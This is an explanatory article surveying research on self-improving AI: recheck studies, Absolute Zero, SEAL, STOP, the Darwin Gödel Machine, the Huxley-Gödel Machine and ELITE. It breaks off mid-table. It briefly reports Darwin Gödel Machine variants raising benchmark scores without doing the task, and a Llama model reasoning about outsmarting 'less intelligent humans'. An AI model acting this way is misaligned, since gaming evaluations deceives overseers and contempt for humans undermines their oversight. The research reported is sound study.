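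Reasoning models often recheck an answer in their chains of thought after reaching it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined these rechecks in eight models on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the rechecks confirmed the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rechecks took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its answers, it corrected five wrong ones, all by fixing the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

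Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on reasoning chains with varying numbers of rechecks after the first answer. Models trained on chains with six candidate answers were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on chains with one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. These figures leave out any mistake a model notices before its first answer, so reasoning models may correct themselves more than the figures suggest.

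### Absolute Zero: inventing problems to practise on

Training on checkable tasks requires problems, which people usually select. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) had one model invent the problems as well as solve them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program returns. The model sees some of these parts and must work out the rest.

Take a program that reverses a word and removes the vowels, so that "banana" becomes "nnb". It can supply all three types of task:

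- **Deduction:** given the program and "banana", predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and "nnb", find an input that produces it. "Banana" is correct, and so is "bnn".
- **Induction:** given examples such as "banana" → "nnb" and "cat" → "tc", with a short description, write the program. It must also work on examples that the model has not seen.

In Absolute Zero, the model proposes a Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to find the true output. The system rejects programs that crash, call certain risky functions or give different results on two runs. It also uses Python to check the model's solutions. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

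The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts:

| Successes in four attempts | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always solves or never solves, since the solver would learn little from either. For any other problem, the reward is 1 minus the solve rate. This formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problem that the solver solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. As the solver improves, problems that used to be hard become trivial and no longer earn a reward, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

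The main experiments started from two versions of Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B, the plain version and one specialised in code. The code version's average over nine maths and programming benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it was trained only on code puzzles. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 maths problems that people had chosen, averaged 48.6.

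The plain version scored 46.8, below that rival and about level with Alibaba's own chat version of the same model, which scored 46.7. In this case, training on invented problems worked about as well as a conventional training process, and the record depended on starting from the code version.

"Zero data" applies only to this last stage of training. Qwen had already learned from enormous amounts of text and code, nearly all of it written by people. This earlier training mattered a great deal, as the gains grew with the size of the starting model, from 5.7 points for the smallest to 13.2 for the largest. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 3.2. Llama also occasionally wrote disturbing passages while reasoning, including one about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training still needs human oversight.

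### SEAL: writing notes and training on them

SEAL, published in June 2025, is mainly a way for a model to learn facts, whereas Absolute Zero is a way to improve its skills. A model given a document can answer questions about it only while the text stays in the prompt. Training the model directly on the document helps surprisingly little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues therefore had the model write study notes and train on those instead (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025).

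SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. Brief training on these notes adjusts the model's weights, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage. The outer loop improves the model's note-writing. The model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and the system tests every set in the inner loop. It keeps the set that led to the best answers for each passage, discards the trial updates, and trains the model to write more notes like the ones it kept. Each set gets three trials, so one round of the outer loop takes 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two high-end chips.

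After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on new passages:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
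| SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's notes beat those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, though only narrowly for single passages. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. The untrained model scored 49.4% when told to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing its implications, and two rounds of training raised that to 55.6%. Across the five wordings tested, two rounds added between 2.5 and 11.4 points, so the training helps, but a person's choice of prompt mattered about as much. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), has the model write its own note-taking instructions.

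The second test used visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Here the "notes" are training settings, which determine whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples, how fast the model learns and how many times it goes over them. A very small Llama model solved none of the puzzles without extra training. It succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts (20%) with settings it picked before the outer loop, and in 29 of 40 (72.5%) with settings it picked afterwards. The test used just eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

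SEAL also suffers from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes earlier learning by changing the same weights that store it. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined. Its performance did not collapse, but a system meant to keep learning for months would need a way to protect what it has already learned.

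### Does the training add ability or sharpen it?

A common objection is that training on checkable tasks only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do sometimes. Testing the original and trained models once per problem can't show whether this is true. If the original model solves a problem one time in 50, it will usually fail on a single try but will almost certainly succeed at least once in 250 tries.

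In April 2025 Yue and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Absolute Zero, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but with enough tries the original models solved more than the trained ones. Training made good solutions more frequent but also narrowed the range of approaches the models would try.

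Luck may account for some of the original models' success. Answers in one popular maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model with hundreds of tries can hit the right one through faulty reasoning. Luck is a weaker explanation in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. The length of training may matter more. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original never solved, however many tries it had.

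Absolute Zero's results fit sharpening fairly well, since better starting models have more to sharpen and did gain more. SEAL's puzzle test could hardly have shown anything but sharpening, given how the researchers chose the puzzles. SEAL's test on passages is different because the passages contain facts that the model could not previously recall, but those facts came from outside the model.

Even if the objection is right, sharpening can lead to new abilities. Suppose a task takes 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish without a mistake about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so about 82% of the time. No single step is new, but the model can now usually complete a task it used to fail most of the time, and it can train on the results.

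There seem to be limits. Chen and colleagues describe a class of search procedures that models can carry out but can't learn from worked examples. They also cite experiments in which a model's coding score rose during training and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the checker was accurate throughout. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that this kind of training explains much of the recent progress in code and maths, but doubts that it also produces the harder-to-check abilities a model would need to direct its own improvement.

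### Four questions, and a substitute for human judgement

| | Self-Refine | Absolute Zero | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the loop change? | One answer | The weights | The weights |
| Who or what is the evaluator? | The same model | Python | Questions with known answers |
| Is the system better at the next improvement? | No | Slightly, at most | Yes, in writing notes |
| Do the gains continue? | Most come in the first rounds | Larger models were still improving after 200 training steps | They shrink after two rounds |

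Absolute Zero trains one model both to set problems and to solve them, a loop that resembles recursive self-improvement. Training the model to set better problems contributed little to its score. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solving, the average fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4.

SEAL comes closer to passing the strict test, in which a changed system must beat a frozen copy of itself at making the next improvement. The trained note-writer reached 47.0% on new passages, compared with 39.7% for the untrained one. Although the outer loop makes the model better at taking notes, the facts it then learns from a passage don't make it better at running the outer loop, so the recursion is narrow.

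Chen and colleagues argue that anyone who builds an improvement loop assumes that some signal can replace a person's judgement. They rank these signals from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that the evidence of improvement is stronger where the signals are more reliable. The ranking explains why Self-Refine failed at maths while Absolute Zero could be trained using a program runner. But it is the survey's own interpretation of a very young literature, and it has exceptions. One system they cover improved at maths, science and programming by training on solutions it had checked itself, with no answer key.

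The need for a good signal also determines where people build such loops. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the self-improving systems it surveyed rely on a target that a machine can check. Across 22 subject areas, whether an area had a loop depended on whether a machine could check the results, not on how good models already were in that area.

A checker can test whether a model's answer is right, but not whether the question was worth asking. Chen and colleagues treat judging the questions as a separate problem that better checkers won't solve. SEAL's model never chose which passages to study. Absolute Zero's model invented its own puzzles, but Zhao and colleagues had already decided that puzzles about short programs were worth practising.

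## Agents that rewrite their own program: STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-Refine changes a single answer, and Absolute Zero and SEAL change a model's weights. A system can also rewrite its scaffold, which is code. In 2023, STOP rewrote a scaffold of a few lines, and in 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote a complete coding agent.

### STOP: an improver applied to itself

People usually write scaffolds by hand. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, treated the writing of a scaffold as one more programming task for the model. They started with a short program that they call an improver. Its inputs are a program *s* that needs improving, a scoring function *u* (the utility) and a language model *L*. The first improver, which the researchers wrote themselves, asks the model for several better versions of *s*, scores them with *u* and returns the best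 one:

improved program = I(u, s, L)

The utility measures how good a program is. To measure how good an improver is, STOP runs it on a set of practice tasks and averages the scores of the programs it returns. This average is the meta-utility, *û*:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the practice tasks

Suppose an improver receives three programs and returns versions that score 60%, 70% and 80%. Its meta-utility is the average, 70%. If a change to the improver raises that average to 75%, the change is an improvement, and nobody has to judge the improver's code to know this.

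An improver is itself a program, and the meta-utility is a score for it. STOP can therefore give the improver its own source code to work on. In round *t*:

I(t) = I(t−1) applied to (û, I(t−1), L)

The old improver prompts the model for new versions of the improver and tests each one on the practice tasks. The best version becomes the improver for the next round. Scoring one candidate takes many model calls, because the candidate has to run on every practice task and each run calls the model several times.

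For practice, the researchers chose a puzzle called learning parity with noise. It is hard, and it is not widely known, so the model was less likely to have seen ready-made solutions. Each example is a string of ten zeros and ones with a label that shows whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. A program has to work out the rule from the examples and label new strings. While the model was rewriting the improver, it saw only a template with blanks in place of the puzzle, so it could not tailor the improver to parity problems.

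### Strong and weak models in the same loop

With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. Only three of GPT-3.5's 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%. Yet GPT-3.5 started ahead, with its first improver scoring 65% compared with 61% for GPT-4, whose more ambitious programs more often ran out of time.

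GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but it often implemented them badly. In one case, its new strategy had a small chance of replacing random pieces of text in each line. A short puzzle program often still worked after this, but the improver, which is longer, did not. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

Applying an improver to itself therefore doesn't guarantee progress. Unlike a mistake in an ordinary program, a mistake in the improver can spoil every later round. Three models are too few to show how good a model must be before the loop starts to help.

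GPT-4 proposed many search strategies. The most common was beam search, which keeps a short list of the best versions so far and extends each of them. Another was simulated annealing, which can escape dead ends because it accepts some changes that lower the score, though fewer as the search goes on. GPT-4 also proposed genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine earlier versions. Many of these algorithms would have changed random characters, which nearly always breaks a program, but in the workable ones the language model wrote the mutations.

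The training data for this version of GPT-4 ended in 2021, before the publication of Tree-of-Thoughts, a scaffold that resembles GPT-4's beam search. So GPT-4 can't have copied that scaffold, although beam search itself is decades old.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds of self-improvement, and tried it on five new tasks:

| Task | Starting program | After the first improver | After the self-improved improver |
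|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to places at low cost | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The self-improved version did better on all five tasks, so its improvements weren't specific to noisy parity puzzles. The gain on the facilities task was tiny, though, and because this improver was picked for its good results, it may be better than most self-improved versions.

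These results don't show whether STOP is recursive. The researchers point out that an improver that is better at puzzles isn't necessarily better at rewriting improvers. The hand-written first version might also have made progress if they had applied it repeatedly. They say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because the model never changes, and they did not think its scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

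### ADAS, Gödel Agent and SICA

The next systems differ mainly in what they let the model change. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a designer agent writes the code of other agents, while the designer itself stays the same. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent rewrite both the code that solves tasks and the code that does the rewriting while it runs. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, which can edit any part of its own code and always builds on its best version so far.

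### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a coding agent that, like SICA, edits its own code. It replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It also borrows from Darwinian evolution the idea of developing many lines of descent at once, so it stores every working version in an archive, and any of them can become the starting point for a new one.

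The archive began with a single, deliberately simple agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. It solved 20.0% of the tasks the researchers used from SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of the bug-repair benchmark.

Each iteration starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. The system draws it at random, but gives some agents a better chance than others. An agent's weight in the draw is

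weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first factor grows with the agent's benchmark score, most steeply around 50%. The second shrinks as the agent produces more children that can still edit code. Dividing an agent's weight by the sum of all the weights gives its chance of selection. For an archive of three invented agents, the numbers would be:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
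|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 3 | 0.012 | 3% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 71% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 26% |

Agent C has the best score, but the system has already tried four variations on it. B is nearly as good and unexplored, so it is the most likely parent. A has a small chance of being chosen, which never falls to zero.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, looks for a weakness in the parent. It receives the parent's source code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's attempted repair and the test results. The researchers prompt it to propose one improvement that would help with any project, written as a feature request that a software engineer could carry out. They used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models then available, but they say the agent could in principle do this step too.

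The parent then carries out the request like any other coding task, except that it edits its own code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the changes using the tools the parent already has. If an earlier iteration gave the parent a better editing tool, the parent can use that tool to edit itself, which could make the process recursive.

In one iteration, the parent agent could change an existing file only by overwriting it. To correct one word in a 1,000-line file, the model had to write out every line and could damage any of them. The child got a command that replaces one passage with another. The command fails if the old passage is missing or appears more than once, which stops the agent from changing the wrong place. Many later agents descended from the child.

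The system tests each child in stages to save money. The child first attempts ten tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140, for a total of 200.

Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's. The system discards the others, since they can neither solve tasks nor modify themselves. The main experiment produced one child in each of 80 iterations, and about half of the children could still edit code.

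### Why the archive keeps weaker agents

Two ancestors of the best final agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, says some of these weaker ancestors had features that led to breakthroughs in their descendants.

Some features may help only in combination with others. An agent that writes three candidate repairs, for example, may gain little until it has a good way of choosing among them. An idea can also work badly in one implementation and well in another. An archive of earlier agents lets the system return to one of them and try again.

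Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the system at a time. They also ran the same experiments on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in languages including C++, Rust and Python. OpenAI's small o3-mini model solved the Polyglot exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still edited the agents.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
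| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. One bad change was enough to hold it back, because every later version had to build on that change. STOP has the same weakness because it also keeps only one improver at a time.

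Always choosing the best agent as the parent worked much better, but it still ended about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues designed this version to imitate SICA. SICA itself did better, rising from 17% to 53% in 15 iterations on a random set of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It began with more tools and had some help from o3-mini, so the results are not directly comparable. But SICA shows that an agent can reach a score similar to the full system's without branching from weaker agents.

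SICA's record also shows how unreliable a score on 50 tasks is. In three consecutive iterations, it scored 44%, 27% and 53%. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will often score seven points too high or too low on 50 tasks by chance alone. A system that always builds on the highest-scoring agent may therefore build on one that was just lucky. Building on many parents gives some protection against this.

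### How much came from self-improvement?

In the fourth version in the table, the starting agent makes every edit. The system still keeps an archive and produces better and better coding agents, but none of them edits code for the next generation. This repeats ADAS's approach and separates the effect of self-improvement from the effect of searching through many designs.

The version with a fixed editor raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, and the full system raised it by 30, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not require self-improvement. On Polyglot, the fixed-editor version gained 14 points and the full system gained 24. Most of the progress came from trying many designs and keeping the good ones.

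Self-improvement still made a difference, and a second result supports this. When improved agents edited themselves, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. The improved agents broke their own programs less often, which measures skill at self-modification more directly than a score on fixing other people's bugs.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The full system's SWE-bench result comes from a single run, so luck may account for part of the 11-point difference. However, in three runs of the cheaper Polyglot experiment, the best agents averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method seems to give similar results each time. The full SWE-bench run also cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement and without the archive cost about $10,000 each. With the same budget, the version with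 a fixed editor could have run about twice as long, but its gains had tapered off quickly, so the extra time might not have helped much.

### What the agent added to itself

The final SWE-bench agent had collected six main changes to its code, in this order:

1. It checks its own repair before handing it in, and tries again if the repair is empty or changes only test files.
2. It can view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
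3. It can replace one passage of a file without rewriting the rest.
4. When a conversation gets too long for the model, it summarises the older part and continues.
5. It writes up to three candidate repairs, runs the project's existing tests on each, and picks the best.
6. It shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results before the next attempt, and asks a model to choose between repairs only if their test scores are tied.

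The Polyglot agent changed in similar ways. It began making up to three attempts at a task, with access to the test results from earlier attempts, and its editing tool gained commands for inserting text and undoing a change.

None of these ideas would surprise an engineer who builds coding agents. Several of them fix shortcomings that the researchers deliberately left in the starting agent, such as the tool that could only overwrite whole files. The fairest comparison is therefore with a good agent that people built around the same model. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Darwin Gödel Machine solved 50.0%, so in two weeks it had practically caught up with what human engineers had achieved with that model, though it did not match the best commercial agents of the time.

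On the Polyglot benchmark, the final agent far outperformed Aider, an open-source coding agent whose developers had tested it on Polyglot for more than a year. But Aider's developers also had to serve ordinary users, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had only the benchmark to optimise for.

### Did the improvements work elsewhere?

An agent that has spent 80 iterations on one benchmark may have adapted to it. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the starting agent scored 14.2%. The gain was real, but the smaller test made it look bigger. When many agents take a short test, the top scorer is usually good but also owes part of its score to luck. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may also be slightly too high, since the researchers measured it on tasks they had used to pick the winner.

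According to the researchers' own list, those 200 tasks also came from only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, with 153 from Django alone.

There was another possible route for overfitting. When o1 diagnosed a failure, it could see the benchmark's hidden tests for that task, so its feature requests could in theory have passed on hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues read through the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. They also tried the finished agents with other models and on other tasks, where such hints would have been useless:

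| Where the agent developed | Where they tested it | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
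| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that developed on SWE-bench did well almost everywhere. On Polyglot, which it had never attempted, it did nearly as well as the agent that had developed there. This makes sense because better tools for viewing and editing files are useful for nearly any programming task.

Switching from the older Claude model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not raise the starting agent's score, but it raised the final agent's score by 9.5 points. The starting agent's crude tools had evidently limited the newer model. Improving both the scaffold and the model can therefore help more than improving either alone.

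The Polyglot agent transferred much less well. It gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and little more than one point on Polyglot when the researchers replaced o3-mini with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues present the Claude results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the evidence is weak because a one-point difference could easily be chance. The changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

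Transfer between programming languages worked better. In a separate run, the system practised only on Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as one that had practised on all of them, and clearly better than both the starting agent and Aider.

### What a run costs

A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000, most of which probably went on testing rather than writing new code. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing the roughly 40 child agents that could still edit code would cost about $14,000, not counting the longer tests. Running one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost about $5.

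SICA's 15-iteration run cost about $7,000. It based half of an agent's overall score on solving tasks, a quarter on low cost per task, and a quarter on speed. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores agents only on how many tasks they solve, and its better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent. Writing and testing three repairs instead of one takes more calls to the model, so part of the higher score came from spending more on each task.

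Zhang and colleagues reply that teams of expert engineers are also expensive, and that models keep getting cheaper. This is a reasonable defence of the method in the long run, but in 2025 anyone who only wanted a good agent could download OpenHands for free.

### What people still decided

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its scaffold, not the weights of the models it used (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and o1). The researchers suggest that a future version could also rewrite the code that trains its model, but that would need far more computing power.

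People also wrote the rules of the search, and the agent could not edit them. These rules included the formula for choosing parents, the conditions for entering the archive and the prompt that asked o1 for improvements. Since all of them are code or text, a coding agent could in principle improve them. Zhang and colleagues left them alone because of the expense. Comparing two selection rules would require a long search with each, and a single search already took two weeks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Hyperagents, a later system, as one that can edit its own procedure for making changes.

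Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it judged its rewrites. It used a benchmark that people had chosen and that stayed the same throughout. Zhang et al. and Sakana AI report that some variants raised a score without doing the task.

However, a fixed evaluator lets everyone compare the first agent with the last, because the tests never changed. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a coding agent as self-evolving only if the agent keeps and reuses its changes and then does better than its earlier version under similar conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets this standard.

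### Is it recursive, and does it continue?

The third of the four questions is whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement. This is easier to answer for the Darwin Gödel Machine than for most systems, because the version in which the starting agent makes every edit is very nearly the frozen copy that the strict test for recursive self-improvement requires. The full system beat that version by 11 points on SWE-bench and by 10 on Polyglot, and produced more child agents that worked. On this evidence, the Darwin Gödel Machine is recursive in a limited sense. It got better at editing its own scaffold, but o1 diagnosed its weaknesses and a fixed formula chose which agents to develop, so neither of those steps improved.

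The full system was still finding better agents late in the run, after the version with a fixed editor had slowed down, but Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer run would bring further gains. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities better, but it can't supply all the abilities the model lacks, so each model probably limits how far the gains can go.

SICA seems to have reached such a ceiling on competition maths and difficult science questions, where Robeyns and colleagues found little improvement over several iterations. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% on the maths and 79% on the science, but the agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged only 76% across the two. The researchers suspect that some of the agent's added reasoning steps lowered performance by interrupting a model that already reasoned well by itself.

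In May 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score of 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified was about as good as that of any open-source agent built on the same model, but by early 2026 the best models solved 80.9%. Most of that progress can't have come from this kind of search, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's results depended on a model that was soon out of date. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 in the finished agent added almost a third as many points as the two-week run had.

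A later version of the paper acknowledges that newer models can do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, so some of the six changes may be unnecessary today. Zhang and colleagues expect other parts of the scaffold, such as external memory and several agents working in parallel, to remain useful for harder tasks because no model can absorb them into its weights. Ren and colleagues describe a newer self-modifying agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which adds tools to its own scaffold while working on a task, without a long search beforehand.

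The comparison with the frozen editor also does not test one of the system's central assumptions. The Darwin Gödel Machine favors parents with high benchmark scores because Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at fixing bugs will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because both are coding tasks. But the search needs agents whose descendants will perform well, and a benchmark score measures only the agent's own performance. The best agent's ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 both scored lower than their own parents.

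## Are better coding agents also better improvers? The Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE

The Darwin Gödel Machine's two low-scoring ancestors are only anecdotal evidence. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) studied whole family trees of self-modifying agents and found that an agent's score on coding tasks only weakly predicts its descendants' scores. Their system, first released in October 2025, therefore chooses which agent to develop based on how well its descendants have performed.

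### Rating an agent by its descendants

The system takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. For each agent, the researchers would like to know how good the best agent in its clade will be when the search ends. Nobody can know that in advance, so the system estimates it from all the tests so far:

estimate = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks they attempted

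Suppose three agents have two children each, and all nine have attempted 20 tasks:

| Agent | Solved by the agent | Solved by its children | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 and 8 | 26/60 = 43% |
| B | 10 | 10 and 11 | 31/60 = 52% |
| C | 8 | 13 and 15 | 36/60 = 60% |

A is the best of the three parents at coding, but it has the worst children. If the Darwin Gödel Machine chose the next parent from these three, it would be nearly three times as likely to pick A as C. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick C. Both systems could also build on C's second child, which solved 15 tasks, so the new measure matters most for deciding which older agents to use as parents again.

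For each agent, the system draws a random number from a range around the estimate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wider for agents with few test results, which gives them a chance of being picked.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also reduces testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA test each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away, and continue even if it fails the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time and can abandon a poor one early. It creates a new agent only when the current number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests run so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

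### How weak the link is

To test the assumption, Wang and colleagues took the finished family trees and noted the best score among each agent's descendants. They then calculated how well each system's way of rating parents predicted it, giving more weight to ratings based on more tests:

| System and what it uses to rate parents | Correlation on SWE-bench Verified | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
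| SICA: the agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: the agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: pooled scores | 0.778 | 0.626 |

An agent's own score accounts for only 8% to 20% of the variance in its best descendant's score. Even that may overstate the link between coding skill and skill at self-improvement, because children inherit most of their parent's code. A strong agent that was very bad at editing its own code could still have fairly strong children.

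The pooled estimate has an advantage in this comparison because it includes the results of some descendants. The researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant, since otherwise the estimate would have included the result it was meant to predict. But related agents share code, so results from the other branches are still informative about the excluded one. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench Verified falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's. The three systems also grew different trees, so their correlations were measured on different agents.

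Choosing parents this way helped a little. The starting agent solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. SICA reached 50.0%, but it kept failing after 360 tests because its prompts had grown too long for the model. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1%.

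The difference in computing time was much larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Much of this saving probably comes from editing and testing agents in parallel, which other systems could do without adopting the new measure.

### The link to the original Gödel machine

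Schmidhuber, who designed the original Gödel machine, is one of the researchers behind the new system. The paper proves that a machine with access to the true value of the descendant measure, instead of an estimate, could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof requires several conditions:

- Only the final agent's score counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task never changes.
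- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed, known budget.
- The machine only ever chooses between its current version and the newest child.

Under these conditions, the best choice is the version that leads to the highest expected final score. The true measure gives exactly that score, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem doesn't show how close the actual system comes to a Gödel machine, because the system has only an average of past test results. Wang and colleagues state the result without conditions in the abstract on the conference website, but limit it to "certain assumptions" in the abstract of the *Huxley-Gödel Machine* proceedings entry.

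### ELITE: improvement without task scores

If benchmark scores are a poor guide to which agent to develop, a system might manage without them. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues tested this with ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. Schmidhuber is a co-author of this paper too. Each of ELITE's ten rounds has four steps:

1. A language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven separate improvements, each addressing a specific limitation.
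2. The agent carries out each proposal on a fresh copy of itself, which produces seven children with the same parent.
3. Scripts reject any child that doesn't run, lacks a required function or changes files it shouldn't.
4. The agent reviews summaries of the remaining children, reads the most promising changes in full, and writes one new version that combines those that fit together. If this version fails a stricter set of checks, the parent stays.

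In one round, two children changed the tool that runs commands. The first child's version reported whether a command had failed but timed out when the output was very long. The second child's version could read long output but didn't report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output and the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two older systems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model throughout. The older systems used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. ELITE never ran those tasks until its search was over. The scores are averages of three runs:

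| | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Hours per run |
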